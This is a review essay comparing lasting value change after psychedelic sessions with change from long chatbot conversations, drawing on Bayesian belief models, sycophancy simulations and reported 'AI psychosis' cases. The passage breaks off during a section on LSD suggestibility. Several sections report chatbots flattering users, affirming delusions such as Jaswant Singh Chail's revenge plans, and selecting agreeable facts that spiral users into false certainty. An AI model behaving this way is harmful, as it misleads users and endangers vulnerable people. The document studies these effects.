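# Psychedelic transformation as an analogy for deep value change through AI conversation

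## What is being compared

Psychedelic drugs such as LSD and psilocybin sometimes cause lasting changes in what people believe and care about. Since about 2025, several writers have compared those changes with the ones that long conversations with an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot may cause. In both cases, a person may end up with different convictions without encountering a new fact or a better argument, and may be glad of the change afterwards. Researchers have studied psychedelics for decades, and therapists have developed practices for using them with some care. If the comparison is sound, some of that knowledge might apply to chatbots.

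Two cases show what the comparison is about. Both are illustrations and describe no real person.

In an illustrative case, a forty-five-year-old lawyer who has put her career ahead of nearly everything else spends a week at a retreat and takes psilocybin twice. During the second ceremony, she feels strongly for hours that she has neglected the people she loves. She learns nothing new about her firm or her family. Two months later she turns down a promotion. After a year she still puts the people close to her first in decisions about work, money and friendship, and she says she is glad it happened.

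In a second illustration, another lawyer of the same age and with the same priorities starts using a chatbot to draft letters. Soon she talks to it most evenings. Over eight months the conversations drift toward what she is missing at home, and the replies are warm and mostly agree with her. No single evening stands out. She too turns down a promotion, and a year later she still has her new priorities and says she is glad.

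*Healing in Community* (Sharma, 2026) describes a real retreat like the one in the first case. In Oaxaca, Mexico, six psychotherapists took psilocybin in ceremonies led by local *curanderos*, or traditional healers. They had come to work through racial trauma, so they arrived hoping for change.

### The drug session and the chatbot

The classic psychedelics are LSD, psilocybin (the active compound in "magic mushrooms"), mescaline and DMT. Ayahuasca, an Amazonian brew, contains DMT and a plant that stops the gut from breaking it down. All of them act mainly on one type of serotonin receptor in the brain and can alter perception, emotion and the sense of self. The effects of swallowed psilocybin last roughly four to six hours, those of LSD eight to twelve, and those of smoked DMT less than half an hour, so a session has a clear beginning and end.

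A facilitator is the therapist, guide or ceremony leader who stays with the person during that time. In clinical trials, facilitators usually meet the participant beforehand, sit nearby through the session, and afterwards hold "integration" meetings, where the two work out what the experience meant. They say little while the drug is active. GreenState's *AI is guiding psychedelic trips* quotes a psychotherapist from the Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies as saying "you try not to talk as much as you can". This is because practitioners hold that a psychedelic's effects depend heavily on "set and setting", the person's expectations and surroundings, and a facilitator's remarks are part of the surroundings.

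A chatbot only replies to its user. Its developer builds it in two stages. First, the developer trains a large neural network on an enormous body of text, adjusting the network's internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The developer then adjusts those numbers further, using example answers and ratings of sample replies by people or other AI systems. Raters often prefer replies that agree with them, which is one suspected source of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

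An ordinary conversation doesn't change the network's internal numbers. It adds to the context, the running text of the exchange, which the software feeds back into the network each time the user writes, so a reply on the three-hundredth turn depends on much of what both sides wrote before it. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) treats this as a possible mechanism of harm, because the delusions that clinicians have linked to chatbots typically develop over hundreds or thousands of exchanges. Memory features extend the effect by carrying material from old chats into new ones. According to Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan's *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced this kind of memory in April 2025. In the same month, the company acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic.

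### Four levels of change

"It changed me" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

A *changed belief* is a change in what a person thinks is true. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) distinguishes a "belief switch", in which a user reverses an initial stance after reading AI output, from a "belief shift", in which the user becomes more or less convinced, with or without reversing their stance. A *changed verdict* is a different answer about one case, such as whether to take a particular job.

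Values are more general. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose questionnaires are among the most established for measuring values, describes them as desirable goals that hold across situations and serve as standards for judging actions, people and events. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) lists ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He considers them near-universal, so people differ mainly in how they rank them. He also arranges the ten in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement (power and achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Both lawyers moved along the line between self-enhancement and self-transcendence.

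A person's ranking of values has a short-term and a long-term form. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) uses "value priorities" for the values active during a particular judgment, which respond readily to context. According to the paper, a person's underlying hierarchy usually changes only over years. A *shift in value priorities* may therefore last an afternoon, while *deep value change* is a lasting change in the general principles by which a person judges what matters. The two differ in duration and breadth, but the boundary is blurred. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which a single half-hour exercise, designed to change people's values, still had measurable effects four weeks later.

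A toy sum helps to keep the levels apart. Suppose the lawyer gives achievement a weight of 6 and benevolence a weight of 4. The promotion would serve achievement by 5 points and set benevolence back by 6. The total is 6 × 5 − 4 × 6 = +6, so she accepts. Now let one thing change at a time:

- She reads the contract and finds that the job involves far more travel, so the cost to benevolence rises from 6 to 8. The total is 30 − 32 = −2, and she refuses. Her belief has changed and her values have not.
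- After a moving conversation she weighs the two values equally, at 5 each. The total is 25 − 30 = −5, and she refuses. A week later the weights are back at 6 and 4, and she regrets it. This is a shift in priorities.
- The weights settle at 5 and 5, and a year later they still govern how she spends money, chooses friends and votes. This is deep value change.

Real deliberation is messier than arithmetic, but the sum shows why these changes are hard to study, since the refusal looks the same in all three cases. An experimenter who records only decisions cannot tell which kind of change produced them, and one who measures values only once, on the day of the decision, cannot tell the second case from the third. The lawyer may not know either. Schwartz notes that people are rarely conscious of their values and tend to notice them only when a decision brings two into conflict, so a slow drift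 could go unnoticed until the lawyer is offered a promotion.

A change is *non-evidential* when something other than evidence or reasons bearing on the new view causes it. Reading the contract gave the lawyer a reason, whereas a drug's chemistry or a chatbot's warmth would not, even if it led her to a good view.

Schwartz's scheme fits some changes poorly. Someone who leaves an ayahuasca ceremony convinced that plants have minds may rank universalism where they did before but start applying it to forests. A questionnaire about rankings could miss this change, though the change may affect the person's life more than a swap between achievement and benevolence would.

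### Who has drawn the comparison

Jules Evans, who writes about difficult psychedelic experiences in his newsletter *Ecstatic Integration*, makes the comparison most directly. *What AI harm reduction can learn from psychedelic integration* (Evans, 2025) collects accounts from people who believe they have awakened a conscious being inside a chatbot. In many of them, a person engages intensely with the chatbot, sometimes during a hard stretch of life. The exchange then turns personal, and the chatbot acquires a name. Its replies may then affirm that it is conscious and that the user has a special part in a turning point of history.

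Evans explains this through absorption, drawing on the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann, who studies how believers come to have spiritual experiences by spending long hours with a text, such as the *Spiritual Exercises* of Ignatius Loyola. They memorize the words so deeply that these come up unprompted in thoughts, dreams and apparent coincidences, which they take as proof that the text is true. Evans argues that a chatbot is in effect an endless sacred text that replies and adapts to its reader, so the same process should be faster and more intense. He declines to call such people ill, and instead applies the philosopher William James's test of whether the experience leaves a person flourishing more or less. He finds both outcomes, and proposes that AI users adopt harm reduction methods from psychedelic practice.

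His material consists of self-published books, forum posts and a few public figures, so it favours people with dramatic stories and doesn't show how common such people are. The mechanism also fits prayer and devotional reading better than drugs, because absorption takes practice, often months of it, while a dose of psilocybin works on a beginner in under an hour.

As part of his case for the link to drugs, Evans observes that when someone online suddenly voices strange new beliefs, people in technology circles say the person has been "one-shotted" by ayahuasca, or by ChatGPT. The word comes from video games, where it means killed by a single blow. Know Your Meme's *Oneshotted By A 6D Mesoamerican Ayahuasca Demon* (2024) traces the newer use to posts from March 2023 that mocked unprepared people for taking ayahuasca and then leaving their jobs and partners. By 2024 it had become a stock joke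 about technology executives, and a popular post that October described readers affected in much the same way by the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. Hill (2025) quotes *The Atlantic*'s definition of the term as "to be destroyed and subsequently remade by a single experience".

That definition fits the retreat better than the eight months of evenings. A jokey forum post, *top warning signs your friends are being oneshotted by ai*, applies the word to chatbots but concedes that the change does not always come in one shot. It also repeats a remark by the journalist Dan Brooks that the new self is likely to be "objectively gigafried but subjectively happier", where "gigafried" means roughly that the mind has been overwhelmed. The joke raises the serious question of how much weight to give a person's later approval of the change if it also altered their judgment. But the slang is evidence only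 of how onlookers react, and they see the new belief but not what led to it.

Jacob Riyeff is a poet who teaches English at Marquette University and once belonged to a psychedelic scene. In *Hashish and the Very ai* (Front Porch Republic, 2026), he likens AI enthusiasts to people who build a philosophy around their drug use and regard everyone else as cut off from enlightenment. He thinks using AI and using drugs both change how people think more than what they think, and that both do so from outside, unlike prayer or contemplation. He grants that reading is also an outside influence, and one he welcomes.

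The psychiatrists Hamilton Morrin and Thomas Pollak of King's College London and their co-authors give a more technical version. *Playing with the dials of belief* offers an analogy of "virtual psychopharmacology", in which settings such as a chatbot's memory and manner affect belief somewhat as drugs do. In their paper with the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, Pollak and Morrin also borrow the term "ontological shock". Researchers on psychedelic integration use it for the groundlessness and distress that can follow a radical change in a person's picture of reality; Pollak and colleagues apply it to a disrupted sense of what kinds of beings exist. They also distinguish a single change in belief from "epistemic drift", a more persistent change in how a person forms beliefs. Drift resembles deep value change in that it alters the standards behind many judgments, but it concerns what people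 count as true, so a theory of drift does not necessarily cover what they care about. Shanahan works for Google's parent company, and Pollak and Morrin have received research funding from OpenAI.

Psychedelics are one of several models for what chatbots do. Pollak and colleagues also point to gurus and their students, cults, coercive relationships and *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. In all of these, unlike with a drug, another person responds. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) builds on the idea of a shared delusion to describe feedback loops between chatbots and their users.

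### What an argument from analogy needs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an analogical argument as one that cites accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that they share a further similarity. In this case, the argument is that psychedelic sessions have features A, B and C, and also feature Q. Long conversations with chatbots have A, B and C, so these conversations probably have Q as well. The conclusion is never certain, and its probability depends less on the number of shared features than on whether those features produce Q.

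A battery resembles a reservoir in that both store something and release it on demand. A reservoir runs dry because it releases what it stores, so we can conclude that heavier use will empty a battery sooner too. The resemblance gives no reason to expect a battery to be wet. Likewise, a difference matters only if it affects the conclusion. A battery is far smaller than a reservoir, but heavier use still empties it sooner.

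The comparison between drugs and chatbots is stronger for some claims than for others. If later approval cannot by itself show that a psychedelic change was good, the reason is that the person judges the change by the values it altered, which does not depend on the length of the session. The advice to meet a trained guide beforehand, however, assumes that the experience has an identifiable start. Some similarities also support little on their own. Psychedelics and chatbots are both outside influences, but so are books, teachers and friends, and few people would want a facilitator present for each of those.

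Seven points of comparison bear on these conclusions. The first three are proposed likenesses and the other four proposed differences.

| Point | Psychedelic session | Long conversation with a chatbot | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside influence | A drug starts the change; setting and facilitator may shape it | The chatbot's replies may start it, shape it, or both | How much comes from the person's own wishes and expectations? |
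| Change not driven by evidence | The drug may alter conviction without supplying a reason | Warmth, repetition and flattery may move the user, but so may good arguments in the same chat | How much of the change do reasons explain? |
| Later endorsement | Some people approve of having changed | Some users do too | What is approval worth when the change has altered the standards behind it? |
| Reversibility | The drug wears off within hours; new convictions may stay | The user can stop at any time, but gradual change may leave no clear earlier state to return to | Which changes fade, and can a person undo the rest? |
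| Scale | One person or a small group at a time | Millions of people talk to a handful of models, and one update can reach all of a model's users | Do many small shifts add up in one direction? |
| An influencer that may be optimising | A molecule has no aim, though a facilitator may have one | Training favours some replies over others | Does training produce systems that steer what users value? |
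| No discrete session | A known start and end, with time to consent beforehand | Exchanges spread over weeks or months, often begun for some other purpose | Where would preparation, consent and integration go? |

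## Theory: how a drug or a conversation could loosen and reshape beliefs

The main theories of how psychedelics change beliefs borrow from Bayesian statistics, which describes how far new information should move an existing belief. Researchers have now applied the same mathematics to chatbots, so they can state precisely how the influence of a drug and a chatbot might differ. However, the same equation can describe processes that work by different mechanisms.

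In these models a belief has two parts: a best estimate and a level of confidence in it. Theorists call the confidence "precision" and define it as one divided by the variance, so a narrow spread of plausible answers means high precision. The belief a person starts with is the "prior", the new information is a "signal", and the updated belief is the "posterior". If the prior and the signal both follow a bell curve, they combine like this:

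posterior mean = (prior precision × prior mean + signal precision × signal mean) / total precision

The total precision is the sum of the two, and it becomes the precision of the new belief.

Suppose one of the lawyers rates how badly she has neglected her family, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (badly). She starts at 0, with a precision of 4. Someone tells her the answer is 1, and she gives that testimony a precision of 1. Her new estimate is (4 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 5 = 0.2.

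Two different changes would each have taken her to 0.5. If something cuts the precision of her prior from 4 to 1, the sum is (1 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 2 = 0.5. If the prior keeps its precision of 4 but she also gives the testimony a precision of 4, the sum is (4 × 0 + 4 × 1) / 8 = 0.5. She would state the same opinion in both cases, but her final precision is 2 in the first and 8 in the second. Suppose a friend then tells her that the answer is 0, and she gives the friend a precision of 1. With the loosened prior, she falls back to 0.33. With the heavily weighted testimony, she falls only to 0.44, a third as far. Another message from the original source, weighted as before, would take her to 0.67 in either case. Giving the testimony more weight therefore leaves her more certain than loosening the prior does, and harder for anyone other than the original source to move.

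Repetition can shift a belief as much as trust can. Four independent messages, each with an ordinary precision of 1, have a combined precision of 4. If all four come from one source drawing on the same information, she should count them roughly as one message and stay near 0.2, but she reaches 0.5 if she wrongly treats them as independent.

| Case | Prior precision | Testimony precision | New estimate | New precision | After the friend disagrees |
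|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.17 |
| Loosened prior | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Heavily weighted testimony | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.44 |
| Four messages counted as independent | 4 | 1 each | 0.5 | 8 | 0.44 |

The testimony has the same content in every row. Correctly weighted, it supports a move to 0.2, and the remaining 0.3 is a fairly exact measure of the non-evidential change. But this assumes that the lawyer's original precision of 4 was right. If it was too high, perhaps because she had avoided the subject for years, then loosening it would bring her closer to the truth without any new evidence.

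### Relaxed beliefs

Carhart-Harris and Friston (2019), in *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain*, proposed that psychedelics work mainly by loosening prior beliefs (REBUS stands for "relaxed beliefs under psychedelics"). The model builds on predictive coding, a theory in which the brain is a hierarchy whose upper levels send predictions down and whose lower levels send back only the mismatch, or "prediction error". When an upper-level belief has high precision, it suppresses small errors from below. The paper's example is the belief that walls don't breathe. This belief is normally so firm that people are unaware of holding it and don't notice minor instabilities in the visual signal. Under a psychedelic, the belief loosens and the wall seems to move.

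The proposed sequence runs as follows:

1. The drug activates a type of serotonin receptor, 5-HT2A, on large neurons in a deep layer of the cortex. The theory takes these neurons to encode expectations.
2. The neurons become overexcited and fire out of step with one another. Slow brain rhythms that seem to carry top-down predictions, such as the alpha rhythm of about ten cycles a second, weaken.
3. The precision of beliefs falls. This matters most at the top of the hierarchy, where the brain represents the self, including a person's sense of having a certain character and certain views.
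4. Prediction errors that those beliefs usually suppress, including ones arising from emotion and memory, reach the upper levels.
5. The upper levels may revise their beliefs. As the drug wears off, the beliefs firm up again, possibly in a new arrangement.

Carhart-Harris and Friston compare the process to annealing, in which a metalworker heats metal so that its structure can shift, then lets it cool into a more stable form.

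Lasting change depends on the fifth step, which the equation does not describe. If the lawyer's old prior regained its precision of 4 after the session, with its mean still at 0, the same testimony would move her only to 0.2, as though she had been sober. For the change to last, her prior has to regain its precision around the new estimate of 0.5. Carhart-Harris and Friston speculate that this can happen, but say the idea needs testing. They also suggest that high-level beliefs might be easier to revise than perceptual ones because they are further from the steady correction of the senses. Once the drug has worn off, every glance at a wall shows that it is still, but nothing corrects the lawyer's picture of herself as quickly.

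Carhart-Harris and Friston also propose that in many psychiatric disorders a person holds a painful belief with far too much precision, often because it once served as a defence against uncertainty. Treatment must relax the belief before revising it. In between, small disturbances can have large effects, so they consider a safe environment essential. Relaxed beliefs would also explain why people on psychedelics seem unusually suggestible, which researchers have also tested in trials.

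Most of the evidence for REBUS concerns brain activity and perception. People who have taken LSD show a weaker brain response to an odd tone in a series of identical ones, as if they had formed a weaker expectation of the usual tone. Psilocybin makes people less likely to see the Kanizsa triangle, an illusory shape that the brain fills in from a few notched circles. Alpha rhythms weaken in a brain region linked to the sense of self, and the more they weaken, the more strongly people report that their self dissolved. *Pivotal mental states* adds that in brain-wave recordings of people on DMT, waves travelling up the hierarchy began to dominate at about the moment the experience started. These results fit the theory, but Carhart-Harris and Friston acknowledge that the perceptual experiments do not directly concern high-level beliefs, such as a person's view of their career.

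*From relaxed beliefs under psychedelics (REBUS) to revised beliefs after psychedelics (REBAS)* comes closer, because it measured how confident people were in beliefs about themselves. Four weeks after 25 mg of psilocybin, their confidence in negative self-beliefs had fallen significantly and their confidence in positive ones had risen. A 1 mg dose did not appear to change confidence in the negative beliefs. Larger drops in confidence went with greater well-being and less predictable brain activity, as REBUS would predict. The paper describes its tests as preliminary, and they cannot easily separate precision from mood, because someone whose depression has lifted for any reason will also be less confident that she is worthless.

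### Strengthened beliefs

People often come out of a psychedelic session more certain than they went in. REBUS can explain this if beliefs harden afterwards, but the certainty often arrives while the drug is still active. Safron, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *On the varieties of conscious experiences*, take this as a sign that psychedelics can also strengthen beliefs, an effect they call SEBUS. They also cite hallucinations. If psychedelics only weakened expectations, people should see what reaches their eyes more accurately. Instead, they see faces and insects in random patterns, which suggests that expectations are overriding the input. Safron and colleagues make the same argument about people who come to feel their priorities in life more intensely. The lawyer at the retreat spends hours certain that she has neglected the people she loves, which fits a strengthening of beliefs better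 than a general loosening.

In Safron and colleagues' combined model, ALBUS ("altered beliefs under psychedelics"), the drug's effect on beliefs depends on the dose. Low to moderate stimulation of the deep-layer neurons may make them fire together more strongly, which would raise the precision of the beliefs they encode. The drug may also stimulate inhibitory cells nearer the surface of the cortex, which would damp the prediction errors travelling upward and protect beliefs from contrary evidence. At high doses the deep-layer neurons fall out of sync, as proposed in REBUS, and the highest-level beliefs relax. Some beliefs can also strengthen while others relax, since relaxing a high-level belief may release a lower-level one that it had been suppressing.

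A single session might include both regimes, because even with a high dose, the amount of drug in the body passes through lower levels as it rises and falls. ALBUS, unlike REBUS, implies that an idea on a person's mind as the drug fades could gain extra weight just as her older beliefs are settling again.

Visual illusions offer a way to decide between REBUS and ALBUS. An illusion works because the brain gives more weight to its expectations than to the input, so people should be harder to fool if a drug relaxes their beliefs and easier to fool if it strengthens them. Safron and colleagues expect people to be more susceptible at low doses and possibly less susceptible at high ones. The Kanizsa triangle finding favours relaxation but doesn't show what a smaller dose would do. Safron and colleagues concede that they lack the dose-response evidence they need, partly because most animal studies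 count head twitches. Until that evidence exists, ALBUS has an awkward advantage over REBUS because it allows for both effects and can therefore explain nearly any result after the fact.

The way convictions change is at least a problem for a theory of pure loosening. *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* found that people on the whole moved away from firm materialism, as relaxation would suggest, but that confidence in panpsychism (the view that mind is present throughout nature) tended to grow. A general drop in precision would not by itself push people toward one view. *Computational spirits*, which otherwise accepts REBUS, raises a similar problem about visions. An ethnographer at a shamanic centre in the Peruvian Amazon observed that the beings people met closely matched local beliefs, which is strange if the drug mostly relaxes what people have learned about the world. Noorani and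 Alderson-Day (2020), in *Spotlight commentary*, also urged Carhart-Harris and Friston to pay more attention to context. In terms of the equation, REBUS explains much more about what happens to the prior than about where the signal comes from.

### False insights

McGovern and colleagues have proposed a theory of false insights under psychedelics. *The Relationship Between Psychedelic Use and Positive Adult Development in Emerging Adulthood* draws on this theory to warn that an idea that comes to someone during the experience may seem profound and later prove wrong. People who build such an idea into their daily lives may come to regret it.

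Research on ordinary "Aha!" moments suggests why the feeling is so persuasive. *The Aha! Glow* reports that solutions to anagrams, magic tricks and several other kinds of puzzle are more likely to be correct when they come with a sudden sense of insight than when people reach them by deliberate analysis. One explanation, the "Eureka Heuristic", is that the mind has already tested the idea unconsciously against what it knows, and the feeling is a quick signal of the result. Trusting it is therefore usually sensible. But the paper also found that the feeling biases people's judgments of how good an idea is in open-ended creative work, where there is no correct answer to check against. If a drug can produce the feeling without the unconscious testing, people will trust untested ideas as they have learned to trust tested ones.

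Memory may go wrong in a comparable way. *Psychedelics and autobiographical memory* describes experiments by Doss and colleagues suggesting that after people encounter something on a psychedelic, similar things they never encountered can later feel familiar. Some patients of early LSD therapists "remembered" their births and even past lives. A lawyer who recalls a neglected afternoon from her son's childhood could be remembering a real event, a mixture of several, or something she imagined.

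A false insight raises the precision of the signal, and this can happen while the drug lowers the precision of the prior. If the precision of the lawyer's prior falls to 1 and her sudden conviction has a precision of 4, her estimate becomes (1 × 0 + 4 × 1) / 5 = 0.8, with a final precision of 5. She has moved four times as far as in the ordinary conversation and is exactly as sure of the result. So a drug may both loosen old beliefs and add weight to new ones, which makes it too simple to say that drugs do the first and chatbots the second.

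Testing the theory requires telling false insights from true ones, and often there is no way to do that. Psychedelic Support's *False Insights Are an Epistemic Risk of Psychedelics* notes that this is especially hard for claims about consciousness or the nature of reality, and that other insights are highly subjective. A researcher can check whether a patient's father missed her graduation, but can't check in the same way whether she ought to care about it more than she did.

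### Chatbots as witnesses

*Playing with the dials of belief*, by Morrin and colleagues, applies the same framework to AI. It treats a chatbot's output as testimony, meaning statements that a listener may take as evidence about the world. How much testimony should change a listener's beliefs depends on how reliable the speaker seems, and in the paper's account a chatbot's settings help determine that. A persona may suggest expertise, memory may give the impression of long acquaintance, and warmth may invite trust. Each can raise the precision a user gives to a reply without making the reply more accurate. The paper calls this "virtual psychopharmacology" because the brain's chemical messengers similarly adjust how much weight signals receive. It also considers whether states involving dopamine make some users' beliefs easier to change.

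In the table, this is the case of heavily weighted testimony. The analogy with psychedelics is therefore looser than the name implies. In REBUS, a drug lowers the precision of beliefs in general, which leaves a person open to whatever comes next, whether from a therapist, a song or a memory. A warm persona instead adds weight to what one speaker says. This more closely resembles the false-insight theory, in which something feels more trustworthy than its origins justify.

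Who configures the chatbot also matters. Morrin and colleagues discuss using deliberately configured chatbots to support people's well-being in clinics, and they point out that the same settings could serve extremist recruiters, or political campaigns that clone a politician's persona.

The account is a framework for research, and its central claim still needs a direct test. An experiment would need to vary only the AI's warmth or memory while keeping the content of its replies the same. It would then measure the user's confidence and how far a contrary opinion from another source moves her back toward her original view. Recording only whether she changed her mind would not be enough, since she could reach the same answer because her prior beliefs had loosened or because she trusted the AI.

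Other writers doubt that testimony is the right model, because it assumes a speaker who has a view and a listener who receives it. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) proposes that delusions can be "distributed", emerging from what a person and a chatbot do together. Its main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot named Sarai that he was a trained Sith assassin, after the villains in *Star Wars*, and wanted revenge for historical British atrocities. The chatbot's reply affirmed this, giving apparent support to a belief Chail already held, so it would be misleading to say that the chatbot informed him of anything. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) likewise models false beliefs as growing while the person and the chatbot influence each other, a pattern that researchers can look for in chat logs.

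*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes a further possibility, in which people let an AI system form and maintain their beliefs for them. Someone who has done this may have no firm prior of her own to weigh against the next reply. The equation still gives a result in that case, but it doesn't show that she is no longer doing much of the weighing.

### A rational user and an agreeable chatbot

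Chail's case resembles counting one witness four times, except that the witness was partly Chail himself. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modeled this loop mathematically to find out whether a person needs to be gullible or careless to fall into it.

The model concerns a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether vaccines are safe. The simulated user starts at 50 percent and goes through up to 100 rounds of conversation. In each round:

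1. The user voices an opinion, picking "safe" or "dangerous" at random in proportion to her current belief.
2. The bot draws two pieces of data about the world. Each has a 60 percent chance of pointing toward the truth and a 40 percent chance of pointing away from it.
3. The bot reports one item. An impartial reply picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply picks whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, and may invent it.
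4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The proportion of sycophantic replies can range from 0 to 100 percent. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement of 50 to 70 percent in leading models of the time. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99 percent sure of the false answer.

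In the first set of simulations, the user assumes that the bot is impartial. Each reply then shifts her odds by a factor of 60/40, or 1.5, toward one side or the other. From an even start, a single reply takes her to 60 percent. To pass 99 percent on the false side, she needs replies favoring it to outnumber those favoring the true side by twelve. This rarely happens with an impartial bot. With a sycophantic one, an early lean toward "dangerous" makes her more likely to voice that opinion, which brings more support for it, and so on. Even 10 percent sycophancy raised the rate of spirals significantly. With a fully sycophantic bot, half the users spiralled, while the other half became just as sure of the truth for equally bad reasons.

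Chandra and colleagues compared the sycophantic bot with one that made things up without regard to the user's opinion, and the second bot caused fewer spirals at every level. Sycophancy is worse because each reply depends on what the user has just said. The simulated bot is set up only to agree with the user in the current round, so a spiral can happen without anyone planning to change the user's beliefs.

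They then tried two remedies. The first was to stop the bot from inventing facts, so that a sycophantic reply could only choose the more agreeable of two true ones. Spirals became rarer but still increased with sycophancy, because a careful selection of truths can support a false belief. The second was to warn the user. An informed user starts out considering every level of sycophancy equally likely and works out the bot's true level as they talk. This reduced spirals to around 1 percent or less. They were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when sycophancy was between 10 and 50 percent, but declined above that range because constant flattery is easy to spot. When the remedies were combined, the truthful bot misled informed users more often than the inventing one did, presumably because selective truth is harder to detect.

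The paper's title is accurate, but the danger to ideal reasoners is smaller than it suggests. The user who spirals up to half the time has a false picture of the bot. If a user starts at even odds with a correct picture, probability theory implies that she can become 99 percent sure of a falsehood at most about one time in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Most of the spiralling in the simulations therefore comes from misplaced trust, which Morrin and colleagues think warmth and memory encourage. Chandra and colleagues reasonably reply that even a small percentage of a billion chatbot users is a great many people.

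These results all come from simulations with no human participants, and the model leaves out loneliness, flattery of the person rather than the opinion, and the possibility of asking someone else. They show that agreement alone could be enough to produce a spiral, but not whether it produced the reported human cases. The paper notes that two well-known users, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

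### Philosophical vertigo

In both accounts, the user's prior stays intact and the chatbot outweighs it. Pollak and colleagues describe how AI could also loosen the prior, which would make its effect much more like that of psychedelics. They use "philosophical vertigo" to mean no longer being able to rely on the basic criteria people use to decide what counts as a mind, a person or good evidence. Ontological shock is one of its three components. The second, epistemic destabilisation, is a loss of agreement about which sources and witnesses to trust. The third, affective saturation, is a pervasive feeling that everything is meaningful and urgent because an enormous change is near.

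People can reach this state by a public route or a private one. On the public route, even someone who has never used a chatbot sees advertisements for AI companions, warnings about faked voices and headlines that read like science fiction. The private route is conversation with a chatbot and the epistemic drift it may cause. Pollak and colleagues suggest that the routes reinforce each other, because people whose culture has already begun to doubt the line between persons and machines may be more receptive when a chatbot surprises them. The chatbot can then supply a ready-made interpretation when they most want one. In the equation, public discussion lowers the precision of the prior and the conversation provides the signal.

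The theologian Paul Tillich used the phrase "ontological shock" for the confrontation with one's own mortality, and the psychiatrist John Mack later applied it to people who believed that aliens had abducted them. In psychedelic research, *Navigating groundlessness* is an interview study of how people cope with ontological shock and existential distress after a trip. These people can trace the shock to a particular day. Pollak and colleagues say that many people can also name the moment in an early chatbot conversation when they first felt vertigo, so the contrast between a single psychedelic session and a slow drift through chatbot conversations may be less sharp for the shock than for the rest of the experience.

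Like Evans, they argue that chatbots speed up a process found in religious practice. People who learn to experience an invisible being as real must at first imagine both sides of their conversations with it. A chatbot supplies the other side immediately. It also removes the need for a congregation or teacher, who might have noticed something going wrong.

The proposal is still a set of hypotheses. One is that older people attribute minds to AI less often than younger people, but are more unsettled when they change their view, because the change is larger. A survey could test this. The wider concept of vertigo is harder to test, because Pollak and colleagues allow that it may appear as unusually confident opinions as well as doubt. They also suggest that ChatGPT's changes in April 2025 could serve as a natural experiment. Some members of online spiritual communities date their awakening to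 that period. Nobody has measured whether such experiences became more common. Because memory and sycophancy increased together, even a clear rise would not show which was responsible.

### From beliefs to values

These are all models of belief, and beliefs can change without a deep change in values. For example, the lawyer's estimate of how badly she has neglected her family can move from 0 to 0.5 while the weights she gives to achievement and benevolence stay the same.

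REBUS connects to values through beliefs about the self. If "I am someone who puts work first" is a high-level belief, a drug that relaxes it might make room for different priorities. But people's descriptions of themselves can change while their priorities stay the same, as when someone stops thinking of themselves as ambitious but keeps working weekends.

Active inference, a broader theory from which REBUS takes much of its mathematics, offers a more thorough solution. Its proponents often represent a preference as a kind of prior: a creature expects to end up in certain situations and acts to bring them about. The equation could then apply to values directly. But precision means something different for preferences than for factual beliefs. Lower precision makes a person less sure of a fact, whereas for a preference it means something closer to caring less whether the outcome occurs. Prediction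 errors differ too. An error about a fact shows that the person was mistaken, but a lawyer who expected to become a partner and finds herself at home with her children has not discovered that she wanted the wrong thing.

The experiments and simulations do not settle this question. They deal with tones, triangles, self-beliefs and vaccine safety, and none measures what people care about before and after. Chandra and colleagues can count the simulated user's spirals because there is a true answer for her to move toward or away from. If the subject were how much a career should matter, the same simulation could show her becoming more certain, but it could not show when she had gone wrong.

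## Evidence from people who take psychedelics

Researchers have studied people who take psychedelics in two main ways. Some give volunteers a drug or a placebo and test how they respond to suggestion over the next few hours. Others survey people about their beliefs and values, either before and after a drug experience or only after it. The laboratory studies have better controls, but responding to suggestion is very different from deep value change. The surveys measure something closer to deep value change, but they rely much more on people's own accounts of how they have changed.

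### Suggestibility while the drug is active

In the 1950s, the US Central Intelligence Agency tested LSD in a project called MK-Ultra, hoping to use it for interrogation and "mind control". *LSD-induced increases in social adaptation to opinions similar to one's own* (Duerler, Schilbach and colleagues, 2020) notes that nobody has shown that LSD works for this purpose. Modern experiments are few. The review *A neurobiological perspective on social influence* found only three on psychedelics and suggestibility, all with LSD. No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly tested how psychedelics affect suggestibility.

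In the first experiment, published in 2015, ten healthy volunteers received 40 to 80 micrograms of LSD into a vein on one occasion and a placebo on another. A little over two hours after the infusion, near the peak of the effects, they took the Creative Imagination Scale, in which they imagined a series of sensations, such as an arm growing heavy or the taste of an orange, and rated how closely each resembled the real thing. They gave higher ratings on LSD. If LSD made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 2 times in 100 (p = 0.018).

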